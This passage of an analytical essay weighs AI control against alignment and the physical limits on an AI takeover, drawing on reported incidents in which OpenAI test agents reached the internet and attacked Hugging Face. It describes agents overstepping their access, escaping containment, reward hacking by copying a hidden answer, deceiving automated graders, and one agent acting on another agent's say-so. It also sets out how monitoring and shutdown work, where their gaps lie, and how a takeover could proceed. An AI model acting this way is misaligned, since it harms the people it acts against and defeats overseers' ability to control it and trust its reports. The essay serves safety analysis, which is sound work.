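OpenAI's arrangement seems to be at least partly of the second kind. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries, and lists new paths to the internet among their findings, so the version they attacked must have contained at least one such path. It is much better for OpenAI to find these paths through testing, which resembles searching new code for flaws before releasing it. But the testing relies on models that may have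 reasons not to report everything they find.

The third change is a central system called Control Room, which tracks models across OpenAI's research computers. It stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. If the system goes down, model output stops too, so an agent would gain nothing by crashing it. This is a good design for the same reason that a DNA synthesiser should stay off without a valid signature. Control Room relies on every job being connected to it, and it can't stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers.

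The 35 seconds start with the decision to stop the job. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days, or about 950,000 seconds, before OpenAI began stopping the tests, so stopping the job faster would alone have made almost no difference. OpenAI has therefore also changed how it decides, and responders to the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If 300 agents each wrote 50 words a second, they would produce 27 million words in that half-hour, and another half a million while the halt took effect.

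A machine can make the decision faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the delay but still relies on monitoring to detect the access.

The monitoring takes a lot of compute, with The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* putting the figure at 20%, and a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to cut back on it. OpenAI also wants written safety cases before frontier training continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

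### Bad security or bad motives

People in computer security mostly blamed the Hugging Face break-in on neglected basic precautions. Many people in AI safety blamed a failure of alignment, the effort to get an AI to want what its developers intend. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a position between the two, though closer to the security side. They favour more funding for control, meaning methods that restrict what an AI can do, regardless of what it wants.

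Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument is that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Nobody knows how to reliably give a model the right goals, but companies do know how to monitor it and cut its connections. Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their view that problems will become visible early. The agents were still far from causing serious harm when the public learned of them, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the reaction was fierce.

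They don't claim that the problem is solved. They think controlling agents takes more than 30-year-old security methods, and that control will keep working only if companies invest enough as the agents improve. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their remedies include making companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how companies govern themselves.

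The best argument for alignment is that closing an escape route doesn't reduce an agent's tendency to look for one. OpenAI closed the first routes in early July, and the agents found another within days. OpenAI investigated and traced part of the behaviour to training. One agent was rewarded for cheating by copying a hidden answer, which made such cheating more likely, and this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

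Some agents also recognised that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and another dropped its objections when a fellow agent, which had no authority to approve anything, told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the alignment training had some effect, but a few willing agents among hundreds are enough for an attack to go ahead.

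This side can also cite OpenAI's later decision, in late September, to hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what makes an agent useful, so companies can't simply train it away. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more such incidents and complains that people keep patching AI systems after problems occur instead of thinking ahead.

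Some evidence suggests that the tasks themselves contributed to the incidents. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI now wants to reward models for reporting that a task is broken and stopping. That might well prevent a repeat of the July incidents, but it wouldn't help with a model that tried to escape for some other reason.

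Kapoor and Narayanan seem right about July, when OpenAI already had several of the missing protections. The alignment side has the stronger case about later systems, because the control that did best in hindsight, reading the models' reasoning, works only while models reason openly. These models did, and were highly explicit even about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. Many in AI safety expect later models to learn to reason covertly, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that a model's reasoning isn't always an accurate picture of its motives. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, disputes that control without alignment is enough.

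Physical separation and formal proof don't depend on a model writing out its reasoning, so in principle they could keep working after this kind of monitoring stops working. Tegmark and Omohundro want these protections, but OpenAI's accounts don't describe either being in place for the July tests.

### Protections that nobody turned on

The incidents count against the claim that human defenders will keep control, since that depends on what people do. OpenAI had money, expert staff and early warnings, and still left available protections unused. The incidents don't count against the claim that some actions are impossible for any intelligence. They also provide little evidence about whether a formally verified or physically separate system would be easy to defend, because the agents didn't face one.

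This counts against the claim itself, not just how it was applied, because a protection that people often leave off is a poor one, however well it works when it's on. Suppose a barrier stops 99.9% of the escape attempts it faces, and a company uses it for 95% of its AI's work. If the attempts are spread evenly, about 5.1% get through. Making the barrier perfect would reduce that only to 5%, while using the original barrier for 99% of the work would reduce it to 1.1%. An AI that could choose when to try would succeed more often than these averages, by waiting for work done without the barrier.

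The incidents can't be used to calculate how often containment fails, because successful containment is rarely reported and nobody outside the companies knows how many agents had the chance to misbehave and didn't. The reasons for leaving protections off are likely to last. Developers will still want to know what a model can do without its safeguards, and agents will still be more useful when they are connected to other systems.

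Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to remove the choice. If every powerful chip could run only code with a valid proof, a team in a hurry couldn't skip the check. But those chips couldn't have run the language models in these tests. The rule would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by banning the work that led to it, and companies would probably ask for an exemption for that kind of work.

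## Energy, materials and computing power

An AI that gets past every software barrier still needs energy, materials and computers to act in the world. A defender needs to know whether the laws of physics rule out the actions that would harm people.

### The ultimate limits

No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes 200 million cycles in that time. Roberts points out in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that such delays are unavoidable in any very large computer, because its chips end up further apart as it grows. A planet-sized AI would therefore be slow to coordinate its parts. But people take about a fifth of a second to react, so the delay doesn't help human defenders much.

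In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann worked out a limit on the speed of any computer. By Einstein's formula, a mass *m* contains energy *mc*², where *c* is the speed of light. By quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can change from one distinct state to another only about *E*/*h* times a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. Dividing *c*² by *h* gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. (A later bound is four times higher, which makes no difference here.)

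According to Roberts, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs 130 kilograms. It performs about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10¹⁵ bits per second per kilogram. Bremermann's limit is about 10³⁵ times higher. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips are several times faster. But even if speed per kilogram doubled every two years, computers would take more than two centuries to reach the limit.

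They will meet other obstacles long before that. Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink only by another factor of four before heat starts causing errors. A one-kilogram computer running at Bremermann's limit would also have to use its entire mass as energy, equal to about 21 million tonnes of TNT, which would be hard to contain.

Limits this distant still help a defender if the attacker's task grows exponentially. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and testing one key per step, could try all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys in about two and a half minutes. (Landauer's limit wouldn't apply if the computer erased no information.) Trying every 512-bit key would take it about 5 × 10⁷¹ years. But breaking into a power station or persuading an official takes far fewer than 10⁷⁷ steps, so these limits don't protect against either.

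Roberts also calculates that about 10³⁷ AI chips in one place, weighing about 80 million times as much as the Sun, would collapse into a black hole. He concludes that such limits matter to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to people who think of it as a new technology, however transformative. This seems right, since causing a disaster would not take that many chips.

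### Ships, factories and armies

Practical limits are much closer. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that machines could become better than the best humans at almost everything, but complains that stories of extinction spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing.

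Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligence covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills everyone in 2030. Kaveh objects that moving so much material around the world would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a synchronised global attack without being caught. A novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. Kaveh thinks humans can't be similarly sure of losing to a superintelligence, because in the physical world material bottlenecks and unpredictable events get in the way of even the cleverest plan.

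How long the construction takes depends mainly on how fast the AI's industry can double. If it started with 0.001% of the world's industrial capacity, it would need about 17 doublings to match the world's total. That would take 17 years at one doubling a year, or about a year and a half at one a month. The world economy, growing at about 3% a year, takes 23 years to double once. Kaveh's argument is therefore strong against an AI that starts with almost nothing and tries to take over within months, but weaker against one that has decades.

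Secrecy may also matter less than Kaveh suggests. In *AI 2027*, governments come to trust the AI and let it build openly, so it has to hide only its intentions and the final attack, in which it uses biological weapons. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that this attack is far from certain to succeed if both sides have the powerful new technologies that the scenario assumes. The argument is reasonable, but it requires the defenders to have advanced AI that is really on their side.

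Learning how to make new things also takes time. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, contrasts compiling a program, which returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, with ordering a protein from a laboratory. A thousand consecutive rounds of trial and error would take 17 minutes at one second each, but 38 years at two weeks each. Greater intelligence could reduce the number of rounds needed, and ten two-week rounds would take only 20 weeks. Quinn considers this the main difference between scenarios in which an AI gets advanced technology right the first time and those in which it has to experiment.

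An AI would also need a way to do physical work. Newman (2026) observes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that visible progress in AI has been almost entirely in work done on computers, while robots remain mostly in test facilities and demonstration videos. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. An AI could instead pay or persuade people to do the physical work, but that would give more people a chance to notice something wrong.

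Armies are a further obstacle. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) considers three ways an AI could overcome them: taking control of existing weapons, making its own, or getting leaders to order their forces to stand down. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and its equipment is generally offline, physically guarded and operated by people. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He argues that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

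Steckler concedes that each obstacle could be overcome, and relies on there being many. But like the ten stages an intruder must pass, the obstacles give as much protection as their number suggests only if they are independent. Many takeover stories assume that an army has handed control of its weapons to AI, which would remove several obstacles at once.

Steckler doubts that armies will put their weapons online soon, because they change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. This prediction may be good, but it depends on how institutions behave, and no law of physics prevents people from connecting weapons.

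### A factory the size of a cell

Yudkowsky offers algae as a counterexample to the idea that manufacturing must be slow and bulky. In the dialogue where he discussed proofs about computer chips, his sceptic guesses that the smallest solar-powered factory able to build a complete copy of itself from raw materials would be ten metres across and take a week or so to do it. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre across and copy themselves in about six hours. Plants do the same on a larger scale, mostly from water and carbon dioxide, with only about 1% of their mass coming from the soil.

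Cells are also factories in a broader sense, since their protein-making machinery can follow instructions for many different proteins. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence designing such a system from scratch could probably improve on nature. At one doubling every six hours, the 17 doublings in the earlier example would take just over four days.

Organisms in ponds copy themselves rapidly from common materials, which refutes one version of the materials argument, the claim that physics forbids such copying. But their existence doesn't show that an AI could design a new self-copying system quickly. Evolution had billions of years of trial and error, and an AI might still need many slow rounds of experiments.

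Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that living organisms are so complex that nobody, including a superhuman AI, will ever fully understand or control them. This may be true, but people can use organisms without fully understanding them. They brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. An attacker may need only enough understanding to get one result, and may not care about side effects.

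Energy sets a firmer limit. A cell of that size weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so with unlimited food and light its descendants would weigh a tonne after 60 doublings, or 15 days. In practice the cells soon shade each other, and growth then depends on the sunlit area they cover. Productive algae ponds yield roughly 25 grams of dry matter per square metre a day. Making a million tonnes in a month would take about 1,300 square kilometres of pond, nearly the area of Greater London, which people would notice. Self-copying machines that relied on sunlight would face a similar limit, even if they were several times more efficient. This limit helps defenders against anything that has to be big, but not against something that is dangerous in small amounts.

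### Computing sites that defenders can see

Large computing sites are hard to hide because almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, which must be removed. Roberts puts the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at about 10 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of these chips draws about 125 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Such a site needs high-voltage power lines and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Somebody outside can also cut off its power, which stops everything on the site even if the software for halting a running job fails.

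This advantage shrinks as developers learn to get the same result with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about three.

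The table shows how a training task that needs 10²⁶ operations today would change over three years at these rates. The figures are based on H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Operations needed after three years | Chips | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 5 megawatts |
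| Threefold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.5 megawatts |
| Sixfold | 5 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

The first row describes a large industrial site, and the last describes equipment that would fit in one room. After five years at the sixfold rate, a single server would be enough. The trend may not last that long, and some improvements may work less well at small scale than at large scale. But even at the threefold rate, computing that needs a 40-megawatt site would come to fit in an ordinary office building.

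Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train each of most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders have typically overestimated the number of operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered most of these models.

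Large sites remain relevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so the most capable systems may well keep coming from places that defenders can see. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An AI trying to improve itself quickly would probably want a large site, and cutting the site's power would slow the AI down.

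Running a trained model takes much less power than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of two H100 servers, which together draw less power than a fast charger for electric cars. Switching off the largest data centres could therefore limit how many copies an escaped AI runs and how fast it improves, but it would not reliably stop every copy.

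Defenders could respond by monitoring smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a lot of computing from the start. It adds that algorithms may improve even faster once AI does more of the research.

Another response is to measure what models can do instead of how much computing went into them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would cross each limit only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out later training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Outsiders also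 can't measure it by satellite, so they would need access to the company's models or have to trust its figures.

### If destruction is cheap

Armies, factories and computing sites restrain an attacker who needs to act on a large scale. They would matter much less if there were a simple way to do enormous damage with few resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this possibility in 2019 as the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first greatly strengthen policing and global governance.

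Bostrom's best-known example of a vulnerable world is one in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT would cost only roughly $50,000 as electricity. Nuclear weapons are hard to make mainly because the material for them is scarce and governments control it. Nobody could have known this in 1930. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. If ten million people could make something comparable, and one in a million of them wanted to use it, the world would have ten attackers to stop.

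Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that artificial superintelligence makes this problem more urgent because it could discover unknown dangers ten or a hundred times faster. His first example is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert. They missed this danger even though they were outstanding scientists who knew a great deal about nuclear physics. Carroll's case that physicists know the laws of everyday matter therefore offers little comfort, since physicists can know the laws without knowing everything they permit.

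Nielsen also argues that the same understanding produces both benefits and threats, so restrictions built into one AI system won't keep the threats away for long. He compares making a powerful AI safe to trying to prevent fires by making matches safe. Defence often depends on whole societies changing their buildings, habits and laws, which takes much longer than making a discovery. If he is right, defenders have the harder task here, unlike in encryption, where defending takes less computation than attacking.

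One reply is that the Earth has survived billions of years of natural accidents, so easy ways to destroy everything probably don't exist. Nielsen gives this some weight, but points out that natural processes combine materials at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Somebody who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but might learn enough chemistry to start one that burned across the whole planet.

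The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the friendly world hypothesis, is that such discoveries are extremely unlikely even without much stronger government. He regards the two views as ends of a spectrum and thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the world is not vulnerable. In 2026 he went further and said that simple recipes for ruin very likely exist. He acknowledges that this is a judgement, and people's intuitions about it depend heavily on their training. Castle Bravo and the magnesium planet show that nature can contain hidden dangers, but not how many remain or how cheap they would be to exploit.

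The world's vulnerability also depends on what people have built. Fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades usually keep one fire from destroying a city, so people live comfortably with matches even though arsonists have an overwhelming cost advantage. A match costs almost nothing, while Americans spent over $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, or more than $900 each. Defenders can tolerate such a large cost disadvantage as long as each attack does limited damage.

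Nielsen suggests that people could protect themselves from biological threats in a similar way, by making ordinary buildings safer. He notes that space in a high-security biology laboratory costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property, or less. That price gives a rough idea of what a frightened society could afford, though protecting every building to that standard would be absurd today. However, people would have to pay for most of the protection before the disaster that convinced them they needed it.

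Bostrom's remedy is policing good enough to stop almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, together with much stronger global governance. He calls this an extreme solution, and Nielsen is wary of it because whoever watches everyone gains great power over them. Nielsen would rather develop surveillance whose design limits what the watchers can learn or do. For example, cryptography can let a company check a DNA order for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of it. Mathematics would help defenders here, but the company would still need to know which sequences are dangerous.

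Nielsen doubts that provably safe AI would be enough, because he thinks it works only if good actors build the superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that chips should enforce the rules on everyone, whatever their motives. Their answer depends on dangerous work continuing to need powerful chips from a few factories. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, older chips that people already own, which don't enforce the rules, could do more and more of that work.
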